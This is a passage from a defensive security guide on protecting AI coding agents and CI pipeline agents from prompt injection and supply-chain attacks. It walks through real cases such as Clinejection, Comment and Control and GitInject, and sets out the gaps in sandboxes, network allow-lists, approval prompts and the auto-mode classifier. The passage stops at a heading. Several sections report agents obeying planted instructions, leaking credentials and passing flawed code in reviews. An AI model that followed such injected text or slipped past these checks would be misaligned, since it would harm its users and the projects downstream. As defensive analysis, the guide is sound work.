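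One way to restrict which tools are live while the agent reads outside text is to split the job into two sessions. The first session reads the error report with no shell, no secrets and no way to send data out. It fills in a short form with fields such as error type, file and line number. The second session has normal tools and works from the form and the source code, without access to the report. In the Sentry case, the form would have had no field for the "Resolution" section. A free-text summary is less safe than a form because the first session might copy the attacker's advice into it.

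CaMeL, a research prototype from Google DeepMind, applies this idea more strictly. One model plans the work from the user's request alone, a second model without tools reads the untrusted data, and a separate program checks where each piece of data may go. It isn't part of any mainstream agent, so most teams must rely on the simpler split for now.

Splitting the job is inconvenient for a developer who only wants one bug fixed. Before asking Claude Code to work on a stranger's report, that developer can at least switch it from auto mode to manual mode and disconnect any tool servers the task doesn't need, especially those that can read private data or send messages. The harm a hijacked agent can do still depends on its remaining permissions.

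A person should approve any command, new package, download, network address or settings change that the agent took from outside text, such as an issue, error report or web page. Promptfoo recommends that the approval window show the actual command, the files and destination it affects, and where the request came from. If the window doesn't show the source, a command such as Tenet's looks like a normal diagnostic step.

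A program can compare each command with the outside text from the same session. If a package name or web address appears in both, the program stops and asks a person. Asking only in these cases keeps the number of requests low enough for people to read them. The person should look up the package or command in the vendor's own documentation, not in the outside text that recommended it. An attacker could avoid an exact match by describing the command instead of writing it out, so this check should supplement the package proxy.

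Agents that start automatically when an issue arrives have nobody present to approve their actions, so they should have no tools that need approval. The project also shouldn't treat an agent's verdict alone as enough to pass a security check, since an outsider can influence the verdict.

A team should test its agent against planted instructions, using the same model, tools and permission mode that it uses for real work. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* benchmark is a useful model for these tests. It pairs genuine bug-fixing tasks with instructions planted in issues, code comments and READMEs, and measures whether the agent resists them, still completes the task and notices the attack. The team should add visible requests that resemble its own issues, and repeat the tests after changing models, particularly if the new one is smaller. Tenet says its free tool, Agent-JackStop, hardens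 Claude Code and Cursor against such attacks, and a team could use the same tests to check whether it helps.

**Teams should delete hostile text when they find it.** Closing an issue leaves its text in place for the next agent that reads it. Of the 43 attacks in the census, 34 were still online and intact on November 10, and only one of the targeted projects had removed the item. The team should save a copy as evidence before deleting the text. It should also search its agents' logs for sessions that read the text, and check whether those sessions ran commands, changed settings or saved notes that later sessions will load. If an agent ran a command from the text, the team should clean up as it would after a malicious package.

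## Running agents safely in build pipelines

A pipeline agent is a coding agent that starts automatically in response to a repository event, such as a new issue or pull request. Projects use these agents to label issues, review proposed changes and repair failing tests. Nobody watches the commands as they run, and on a public project a stranger may be able to start the agent.

On GitHub, pipeline agents usually run in GitHub Actions, which many projects also use to build and publish their packages. A workflow file in the repository lists a job's steps and the events that start it. GitHub runs the job on a temporary machine, called a runner, and gives the job a token for the repository. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's agent for GitHub Actions, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. Some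 of these workflows may not let outsiders trigger the agent.

When agents run in build pipelines, the job that publishes a package is often only a few steps away from an agent that an outsider can start. An attacker can use this to get malicious code into a release by opening an issue that contains instructions for the agent.

### How an issue title could reach Cline's users

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and responded to it. Security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could have used that workflow to take over Cline's releases. The attack had to cross four trust boundaries:

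1. **From the stranger to the agent.** Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the prompt.
2. **From the agent to the runner.** Claude had a shell and could write files. A title that persuaded it to install the attacker's package therefore gave the attacker control of the job.
3. **From the triage job to the release job.** The two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that saves a job from downloading the same dependencies every time. The nightly release job loaded its dependencies from there.
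4. **From nightly releases to ordinary ones.** The nightly job held tokens for npm, Microsoft's marketplace and Open VSX, and those tokens could also publish Cline's ordinary releases.

The third boundary is the easiest to overlook. Cline had limited the triage job's GitHub token to reading the code and writing to issues, so a reviewer checking token permissions would have found little wrong. Those permissions didn't apply to the cache, however. A job can't overwrite a cached file, but GitHub deletes old files once a repository's cache passes 10 GB, and since November 2025 it has done so immediately. Code in the triage job could therefore fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then save altered ones in their place.

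Khan tested the first two steps in a copy of Cline's repository. Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He didn't attack Cline's own pipeline, but he had used the cache technique successfully against other projects, so there was some evidence that the later steps would work.

### From the report to the bad release

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried three more times to reach Cline, then published his findings on February 9. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

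Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension stores correctly, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff had checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear there, so the page listed no active tokens. On February 10 someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

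At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish cline 2.3.0 on npm. The only changes were the version number and an install script that installed OpenClaw, the legitimate personal agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* gives StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. The attack did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

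The direct harm was low only because the attacker chose a harmless program. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver a credential stealer. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) dates the public advisory to February 19, too late to warn anyone who installed the release. A one-day minimum release age would have prevented those installs.

The evidence tying this release to the triage agent is incomplete. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Cline says that the flaw could have let an attacker obtain its publishing tokens, and that whoever published 2.3.0 used one of them. But neither Rizwan nor Khan identifies a hostile issue that started the theft.

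Khan found odd failures in the nightly release job between January 31 and February 3. They match the traces left by his own public cache-tampering tool, so somebody probably tampered with the cache before he went public. The triage agent is the likeliest way in, and Khan calls it the most obvious path, but he says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. He also says only that whoever published 2.3.0 "presumably" exploited the same issue.

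### What GitInject tested

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to find out which attacks work in real pipelines. For each run, the program creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, and opens a hostile issue or pull request. It then lets GitHub run the job as usual, checks the result (for example, whether a token has appeared in a public comment), and deletes the repository. The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows from four providers and ran each one five times.

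Each cell in the table shows how many attacks worked out of the number tried. An attack counts as successful if it worked against at least one of the models tested on that workflow.

| Attacker's aim | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Cline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 1/3 | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0/1 | 5/10 |
| Make a review miss a flaw | 1/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | – | 5/6 |
| List private repositories | 0/1 | – | 0/1 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
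| Run up the owner's bill | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 4/4 |

Of the 23 attacks, 15 succeeded, but four of those only waste money. The most expensive case measured cost the owner $1.11 per hostile pull request. The search for private repositories succeeded against GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. The failures, however, are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Each attack gave the same result in all five runs, but five failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate as high as 43 percent.

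Whether an attack worked depended more on how the text reached the agent than on which company made the agent. Six of the nine models refused every attempt to steal data or sway a review through an issue or a pull request's description, but seven obeyed similar instructions in an instruction file.

An outsider can supply that file in an unmerged pull request, because the job typically downloads the repository with the proposed changes applied, and the agent treats the file as the owner's guidance. The researchers tested this on three Gemini models by putting an instruction to reveal the job's Google API key in either the pull request's description or GEMINI.md. The instruction failed every time in the description and worked every time in GEMINI.md.

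An attacker can also target the review instead of the credentials. In one scenario, the pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens in an unsafe way, along with a CLAUDE.md file with a note that a separate team handled such comparisons. Claude followed the file and reported that the comparison was fine, although it flagged the flaw when the file was absent. No command ran and no secret leaked, so the review would have looked ordinary in a log of the agent's actions.

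The problem extends beyond GitHub. The researchers moved two of the Claude Code attacks to GitLab and Hugging Face, and both worked there in all five runs when delivered through CLAUDE.md. The token theft also worked in all five runs on Hugging Face when delivered through the pull request's description, a method that had failed on GitHub and GitLab.

Newer models may help, but not reliably. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused to follow the malicious instructions in both instruction-file attacks, though older models from the same companies had followed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed the instructions in both attacks. The researchers didn't test the later Claude and GPT models that Nakibly and Babo used to replay real attacks from GitHub.

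GitInject's hostile issues failed against all three Claude models, yet Khan's issue title had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 every time. The wording probably explains much of the difference. GitInject's issues contained a request for a token under the pretext of a security audit, whereas Khan asked Claude to install a helper tool before continuing the triage.

The study's set-up also limits what it shows about default settings. GitHub withholds a repository's secrets from jobs that an outsider's pull request starts through the ordinary trigger, pull_request. The researchers therefore switched the Gemini workflow to pull_request_target, which supplies secrets and which Google documents with a security warning. They left the Claude and Codex workflows on pull_request and don't explain how those agents got the model keys they need. On a public project with default settings, the agent might fail to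 start for an outsider's pull request.

### Why simulated tests missed these attacks

Most published tests of prompt injection use a simulator, a program that imitates the agent's tools and returns invented results. Isbarov and colleagues ran three well-known simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, on 69 combinations of attack, model and task for which they also had a live result. The attack succeeded live in 14 of these combinations. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them.

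The simulator missed attacks because its imitation tools don't reproduce everything on a real runner. For example, GitHub's standard step for downloading a repository saves the job's token in a settings file inside the downloaded folder. In the simulator, the model may follow the attacker's instruction to read that file, but the file doesn't exist, so the tool returns nothing and the simulator records a failed attack. On a real runner, reading the file returns a working token.

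Simulators can also raise false alarms. AgentDojo predicted success for 8 of the 55 attacks that failed in live runs, because it didn't reproduce the sandbox and network limits that blocked them. Claude helped the researchers devise another attack, in which text in a failed test's log led the agent to move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked all five times from the repository owner's account, but the job never started from an outsider's account because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks for.

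Overall accuracy is misleading here because most of the attacks fail. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure for every attack, so they agreed with the live results 80 percent of the time, more often than AgentDojo did.

The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, and six of the ten depended on things only a real runner has. The 71 to 100 percent range therefore doesn't describe these simulators in general. Their designers never meant them for pipelines. To find out whether its own pipeline is safe, a team should test a copy of the real workflow in a throwaway repository with fake secrets.

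### Comment and Control

In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University disclosed an attack they called "Comment and Control". They took over three products that run in GitHub Actions: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how they extracted credentials from each one.

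The Claude tool read a hostile pull request title, ran commands, and published the credentials as if they were a security finding. Google's agent revealed its API key after reading an issue and its comments. For Copilot, the researchers hid the hostile text in an HTML comment. This was the only one of the three attacks that needed the victim to act, since someone at the project had to assign the issue to Copilot.

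Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out that the attacker needs no outside server, because the stolen keys leave through GitHub itself. Blocking the runner's access to unknown websites would not have stopped these thefts, since an agent that reviews pull requests needs to post on GitHub.

GitHub's default rule on secrets limits the attack. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests made from forks, which are strangers' own copies of a repository, unless the project picks a different trigger. The rule doesn't cover issues. For example, Cline's triage job had an Anthropic key whenever a stranger opened an issue.

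All three companies confirmed the findings, but their responses were modest:

- Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid $100 and blocked one of the commands used in the attack. Guan says the tool still has far more access than a security review needs.
- Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's system prompt, but left its tools unchanged.
- GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation.

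The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A team that had pinned its workflow to an older version of one of these tools would have had no warning that it needed to update.

Blocking single commands seems a poor way to repair this kind of flaw. Elad Meged of Novee Security later attacked the three vendors' own repositories, in the configurations they ship by default. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he says that each of Anthropic's patches closed the hole he had reported, but that he also learned from it where to look next. By the last round he was recovering secrets without contacting an outside server or leaving anything in the logs. Google's advisory gives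 the Gemini flaw the maximum severity score, 10.0. Google called its fix an update to the trust model, which Meged considers the more honest description.

Meged's company sells security testing, but his account is consistent with Guan's. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Vendors' updates are worth installing, but maintainers also have to fix their own workflows.

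### Setting up a pipeline agent

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks in their set that use pull requests. They also gave the agent five ordinary review tasks to see how much each defence impaired its normal work.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Keep the job's token out of the downloaded folder | 6 | 5 |
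| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files from the pull request | 3 | 4 |
| The three defences above, combined | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four defences | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

The cost figures are rough because they come from only five tasks. The zero for trusted authors is also weaker evidence than it appears, since every attack in the set came from an outsider.

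**Restricting who can start the agent** is the most effective step. The workflow should run automatically only for project members, and a maintainer should start it for anyone else. GitHub can also hold an outsider's job until a maintainer approves it. Approval doesn't limit what the agent does afterwards, so the maintainer first has to read the raw text and check whether the pull request touches any instruction or settings files. Outsiders therefore have to wait for a person, and a busy project loses much of the benefit it wanted from automatic triage.

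A project that still wants to respond to strangers automatically can give the agent a much narrower task. An agent that sorts issues doesn't need shell access. It can return one label from a fixed list, and an ordinary program can check the label and apply it. The project then gives up written replies and automatic fixes.

**Instructions and settings should come from the main branch.** The job should download the main branch and give the agent the proposed changes as a text file, outside any folder where it looks for instructions. The agent then receives a stranger's CLAUDE.md as material to review. GitInject didn't test this exact arrangement, but the instruction-file attacks need the agent to load the attacker's file as instructions, and this setup prevents that. The agent can't run the proposed code this way, so the project's tests should run in a separate job without secrets. When a pull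 request improves AGENTS.md, the agent will also still review it under the old version.

Deleting Markdown files from the stranger's branch is a simpler substitute, but the agent can no longer check whether the documentation matches the code. Deletion may also miss other files that affect the agent, since Gemini CLI loads custom commands from another file type and Anthropic's action accepts custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues warn that any list of such files will fall out of date as vendors add features.

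Neither method stops text in the pull request description from swaying the review. When the researchers took away the agent's ability to merge, the reviews remained just as easy to manipulate. A maintainer still has to read the code, which limits how much time an automatic reviewer can save.

**The job's token should be read-only and limited to one repository.** Setting persist-credentials to "false" in GitHub's standard download step keeps the token from being saved in the folder. This stopped three of the nine attacks and caused no problems in the tests, though a later step that pushes changes will need its own token. Any project can make this change, whether or not it uses an agent.

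Read-only access can still leak data if it covers too much. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack on GitHub's own Agentic Workflows in which an issue on a public repository led the agent to disclose data from private repositories in the same organisation. With a token limited to the public repository, the agent would have had no private data to disclose. That limit also stops the agent from consulting shared code elsewhere in the organisation, so it will review some changes with less context.

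**The job should hold no secrets except the key for the agent's model.** The agent doesn't need cloud keys or publishing tokens. Even the model key is hard to protect. Gemini CLI hides its key from the commands it runs, but GitInject's attack recovered it from the agent's own process. The project should create a key for this job alone and give it a low spending limit. The limit also caps the damage from attacks meant to run up the bill, but someone who floods the project with pull requests can use it up and stop the agent for everybody.

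A project should avoid `pull_request_target` for any job that downloads and runs an outsider's code. The AsyncAPI compromise in July began in a workflow that ran outsiders' code with access to the project's secrets. If an agent needs secrets to review an outside contribution, a maintainer should start that job by hand.

**The release job should be separate from everything an agent touches.** It should start on a fresh machine, download its dependencies again, and use no cache. Khan argues that a trustworthy release is worth a few extra minutes of building. Agents also shouldn't share a working folder. In Novee's attack on OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues, the first agent left a file that steered the second.

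Nightly releases should have their own package name and publisher account, so that a token stolen from the nightly job can't publish the main product. People who want nightly builds then have to install a different package.

Cline now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens. Had it done so earlier, a thief could not have used a token eight days after the company thought it had revoked them all. An attacker who controls the release job while it runs could still publish, with valid provenance. Requiring a person to approve each release would guard against this, but nightly releases could no longer run unattended.

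**After an incident, the project should replace every credential and confirm that the old ones no longer work.** This includes any credentials the agent's job could reach and the secrets of any job that shares a cache or folder with it. After revoking a token, someone should try to use it and check that the registry rejects it, because a management page can be incomplete. Cline has adopted this rule. The project should also delete the shared caches, or the next release may load the attacker's files again.

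Cline then compared every version it had published since December 21 with its source code or its release records. Releases have to stop during such a check, and a small project may lose several days. The project can shorten its exposure by making sure somebody reads its security reports. Khan's report went unanswered for 39 days.

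## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Some malicious packages, skills and issues will get past any vetting. The damage then depends on what the hijacked agent can read, where it can connect and what its credentials allow. A developer's laptop may hold SSH keys, cloud logins and old tokens built up over years, and a coding agent there can normally read all of them. A pipeline runner usually starts empty and holds only the secrets a project gives it.

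### Which condition each control removes

Willison's lethal trifecta also works as a design rule. The defender has to remove at least one of the private data, the untrusted content and the agent's way to send data out. Willison thinks the last is usually the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. He prefers fixed limits to a model's judgement because he thinks even a defence that stops 99 percent of attacks is inadequate, since an attacker will find the 1 percent that work.

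The table applies the rule to the usual controls, with Claude Code as the example for defaults.

| Control | Condition it removes | Main gap | Claude Code's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| File sandbox | Private data, if it blocks reading | Covers only some of the agent's tools | Off |
| Network allow-list | Sending data out | Allowed domains can carry stolen data | Off, as part of the same sandbox |
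| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Most private data | The attacker can use what remains | Left to the user |
| Approval prompts | None | People approve dangerous commands | Replaced by the classifier for most actions |
| Automatic classifier | None | Judges a command without seeing all the code it runs | On in interactive sessions |
| Disposable machine | Private data left off the machine | Results still leave the machine | Optional |
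| Separating data from instructions | Untrusted content's power to steer the agent | Doesn't restrain malicious code | Not included |

Prompts and classifiers leave all three conditions in place and are meant to catch each bad action. They are worth having, but a team that relies on them alone needs them to catch every attack.

### File and process sandboxes

A sandbox makes the operating system refuse certain file and network requests from a running program and anything that program starts. It works the same way whether a hostile issue or a malicious package caused the request.

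In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They also can't change most of the files that could give the agent new powers, such as its settings, skills and list of tool servers. A worm like keyv's couldn't have planted its startup hooks in the project from inside the sandbox. But Anthropic's list of protected files doesn't mention CLAUDE.md, so a team should still check that file for changes.

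The sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead.

Sandboxed commands can still read almost the whole disk, including files that hold keys, so turning on the sandbox doesn't protect credentials by itself. The user also has to list the files to block or turn on a setting that blocks reads outside the working folders. That setting won't protect a key stored inside the project.

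The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, local tool servers and hooks run outside it, so a sandbox rule against reading a key file doesn't stop the built-in Read tool. The Antigravity theft used the opposite gap. The file tools blocked access to the keys, but a shell command printed them. When the sandbox is on, a "deny" rule for the Read tool closes both gaps because Claude Code adds it to the sandbox's rules.

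Some commands leave the sandbox by design. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In auto mode the classifier reviews the retry, but a rule that already allows the command also approves the retry without prompting the user. Teams can turn off these retries. Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work in the sandbox. If a user exempts it, the agent can write a Docker configuration file and then run it with the user's full access.

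The sandbox runtime, a separate Anthropic package, runs the whole Claude Code process inside the sandbox, including its file tools and tool servers. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes it as a beta preview. It doesn't confine editor extensions, which run in the editor's process, so the team has to run the editor itself inside a virtual machine to confine them.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. Anthropic doesn't report how many tasks the agent still completes. Some tasks must fail without extra configuration, because most database drivers and plain SSH connections can't reach the network from inside the sandbox.

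### Network allow-lists

A network allow-list lists the domains that a program may contact. Claude Code's sandbox gives commands no direct route to the internet and sends their traffic through a proxy, a relay program that checks each domain against the allow-list, which starts empty. In auto mode, Claude names the domains a command needs, and if the classifier approves them, only that command can contact them.

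Limiting an agent's network access removes the easiest way to send data out and can also stop malware from downloading its next stage. File and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent can send out any key it can read, and without file limits, it can change other programs on the machine to get network access.

Attackers can still send stolen data through an allowed domain. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, permitted traffic to only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's API. In January 2026 Willison described how PromptArmor got around this by planting instructions that included the attacker's Anthropic API key. The agent used the allowed API to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The "Comment and Control" attacks used GitHub in much the same way.

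Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing access to a broad domain such as github.com can let an attacker send out stolen data. By default, the proxy checks only the domain name a program requests and can't read the encrypted contents. Some services can be made to forward a request to a different site, so the data may not stay at the domain the proxy approved. A stricter proxy decrypts and inspects the traffic, and could, for example, reject uploads that use anyone else's Anthropic key. The team then has to run that proxy and trust it with everything it decrypts.

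The allow-list also doesn't apply to Claude Code's own web-fetching tool, which follows separate permission rules. A team that wants one list for everything should enforce it outside the agent, for instance with a firewall around the container or virtual machine.

OpenAI took a similar approach in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026. It limits outgoing requests but doesn't try to keep hostile text out. Willison likes the design because no model decides which requests to allow. OpenAI's security chief says the mode isn't meant for everyone, since it removes some useful features.

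### Narrow and short-lived credentials

An attacker can't steal a credential through an agent that doesn't have it. When the agent needs a credential, the team can limit what the credential gives access to and how long it lasts. A token for one repository exposes only that repository, and a token that expires in an hour is useless to a thief who finds it the next day. But a worm can use a stolen token within seconds, so a short lifetime can't replace narrow permissions.

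Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. The agent then can't investigate a fault that appears only in production. A person can investigate it instead and give the agent the relevant results, after removing any customer data.

Another method keeps the real key away from the agent's commands. Claude Code can show sandboxed commands a placeholder, and its proxy substitutes the real key only in requests to approved hosts. A malicious package that copies the placeholder can't use it elsewhere. But while the command runs, the package can still send requests that the proxy will authenticate, so the real key needs narrow permissions too.

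Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic, and an approved destination for each masked key. If the user masks only part of a file and the pattern doesn't match, sandboxed commands on Linux can by default read the real file. On a Mac, Claude Code normally blocks the whole file, so tools that use the file to log in stop working.

Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the machine where the agent runs. A proxy accepts a limited credential from the agent, checks details such as which branch the agent is pushing to, and only then attaches the real token. This limits theft of the token, and it also limits misuse because even a hijacked agent can push only to the branch the session allows.

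### What people approve

In principle, an approval prompt can stop any attack that needs a visible command, however the attacker got in.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans, so they do push back when a decision seems worth their attention.

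In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replace one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Cutting the number of prompts should help, but fatigue is only part of the problem, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. The testers were in a prepared environment where a mistake couldn't harm them, and developers might be more careful with their own machines. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product change. Even so, developers would have to reject dangerous commands several times as often as the testers did before a team could rely on prompts.

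Many users have turned off some permission checks. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks.

These results are another reason to keep prompts for a few decisions that a person can actually judge, such as adding an unfamiliar package.

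### Automatic approval by a classifier

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md. It doesn't see web pages, issues or other tool results, so hostile text in them can't reach it directly. But a planted CLAUDE.md file reaches both the agent and the classifier.

In the study of paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0 percent), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that the classifier would have allowed. Having a typical tester review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

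Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an earlier version, in which a fast filter flagged suspicious actions and a slower check then reconsidered them.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
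| 1,000 artificial data thefts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check makes the product usable, because blocking one harmless action in 12 would drive people away, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 8 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

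Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The new version missed 7 percent of these attacks, down from 12 percent, but Anthropic had used some of them to guide the improvements. Among attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, no attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode. With the agents' checks turned off, attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in an average of 0.09 percent of attempts, so most of the resistance in that test came from the models themselves rather than the classifier.

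Automatic review made a larger difference to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI updated its reviewer soon afterwards, so the gap between the two products may have changed.

A classifier is weakest when a harmless-looking command runs hostile code. "Run the tests" looks the same whether or not a library in the project steals keys. The classifier also doesn't check edits inside the project, except edits to protected files, because Anthropic expects people to review those edits through version control.

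### Separating data from instructions

Some designs try to stop outside text from steering the agent at all. Maloyan and Namiot summarise results for three of them, including StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ sends the developer's instructions and outside data to the model through separate channels, and attacks against it succeed less than 2 percent of the time. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions, which cut the attack success rate from 96 to 2 percent.

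CaMeL, the Google DeepMind prototype that keeps untrusted text away from the model planning the work, completes 77 percent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security. The protection accounts for at most the 23 percent that fail, and presumably less, since an unprotected agent would fail some of those tasks too. AgentDojo tests general office-style work, and the design may suit debugging less well, because a developer often can't plan the next step before reading the error.

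The guarantee matters because defences that do well in tests tend to fail when attackers adapt. The survey lists six products and methods that detect planted instructions. Their developers reported that fewer than 3 to 12 percent of attacks got through, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded 78 to 93 percent of the time. The survey gives no adaptive results for StruQ or SecAlign, so their 2 percent figures could be just as unreliable.

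Separation addresses content-channel attacks only, so CaMeL would have no effect on a malicious package that was already running on the machine.

### Disposable machines

A disposable container or virtual machine starts with only the files and credentials the team puts in. Deleting it after the task removes most of what an attacker left behind. A virtual machine gives stronger separation than a container because it has its own operating-system kernel, but it takes more work to set up.

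Anthropic publishes an example container with a firewall that blocks all domains except those on a list. A team can copy it into a repository, but Claude Code doesn't require developers to use it. Cloud sessions need almost no setup and run in a virtual machine, though the team's code is then on Anthropic's servers.

Developers can easily undo the container's protection for the sake of convenience. If they mount their home folder in the container so that familiar tools work, the agent regains access to the keys stored there. Giving the container control of Docker on the host has a similar effect, because the agent can use it to take over the host.

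### The same theft on two machines

Suppose the agent fixing the login bug installs a malicious library. When the tests load the library, it searches for credentials and tries to send them to the attacker's server.

One machine is a developer's laptop, where Claude Code runs with its default settings and the production keys are in the home folder. The other is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh copy of the project. Its firewall allows connections only to Anthropic's servers, the team's package proxy and a Git service. The virtual machine holds a cloud key for a test account with a spending limit, and a Git credential that works for one branch and expires after an hour.

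| Step | Laptop with default settings | Isolated machine |
|---|---|---|
| The tests load the library | The classifier sees an ordinary test command and probably allows it | The same |
| The library looks for credentials | Finds production cloud keys, SSH keys and a broad GitHub token | Finds the test key and the one-branch credential |
| It contacts the attacker's server | Succeeds | The firewall blocks it |
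| It tries an allowed service instead | Has no need to | May succeed, as in the Claude Cowork attack |
| The attacker uses what arrived | Can reach production and private repositories until someone revokes the keys | Can spend up to the test account's limit and try to change one branch for up to an hour |

The isolated machine doesn't prevent the attack, and the attacker may still copy the project's code. But the team only has to replace one test key rather than investigate a production breach.

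Turning on the laptop's built-in sandbox would help, though less. The library could still read the production keys, but it couldn't contact the attacker's server from inside the sandbox. If the blocked connection made the tests fail, Claude might run them again outside the sandbox, and the theft would succeed. A developer who has already allowed the test command wouldn't see a prompt, so it is important to turn off retries outside the sandbox.

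A hostile error report containing instructions to send out the keys would be less likely to succeed on the laptop, because the agent would have to write a command that visibly sent them and the classifier would have a good chance of blocking it. The isolated machine would limit the damage from either attack equally well.

### Code that leaves the machine

No sandbox can stop a hijacked agent from writing bad code, such as a weak login check or a hostile build step, into the project it is supposed to edit. The harm comes later, when other people or the company's servers run the code.

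By default, auto mode lets the agent push to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including the main branch. The team should protect the main branch on GitHub and require approval for changes to it from someone other than the person who ran the agent. Automated tests on the agent's branch should run without production secrets, as they should for a stranger's pull request.

Developers should read the agent's changes before running the project on their own machines. A command typed in an ordinary terminal runs outside the agent's sandbox, so running the tests there even once could let the attacker's code read every key on the laptop.

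## Deciding what to defend first

Few teams can put all these controls in place at once, so they have to decide which to add first. It helps to ask how often attackers have used each route, how many victims one successful attack reaches, whether a better model reduces the risk, and how much the main control costs.

### The method

A team's expected yearly loss from one route is roughly n × s × h, where n is the number of attacks that reach the team in a year, s is the chance each one succeeds, and h is the harm done by each successful attack. A control that prevents a share e of that loss saves e × n × s × h. To rank controls, the team adds up each control's savings across all the routes it covers and divides the total by the control's cost.

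Reach affects n even for a team that nobody has targeted, because a hijacked release of a popular library goes to everyone who updates. For a team that publishes software, reach also raises h, because its own users become victims. A better model lowers s only on routes where the attack needs the model to cooperate.

Nobody has reliable values for most of these terms. The formula is still useful for checking an argument, because anyone who ranks a route highly should be able to say which term is large. Scoring each term from one to five and multiplying the scores would make the ranking look more exact than it is.

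### What the 2026 counts show

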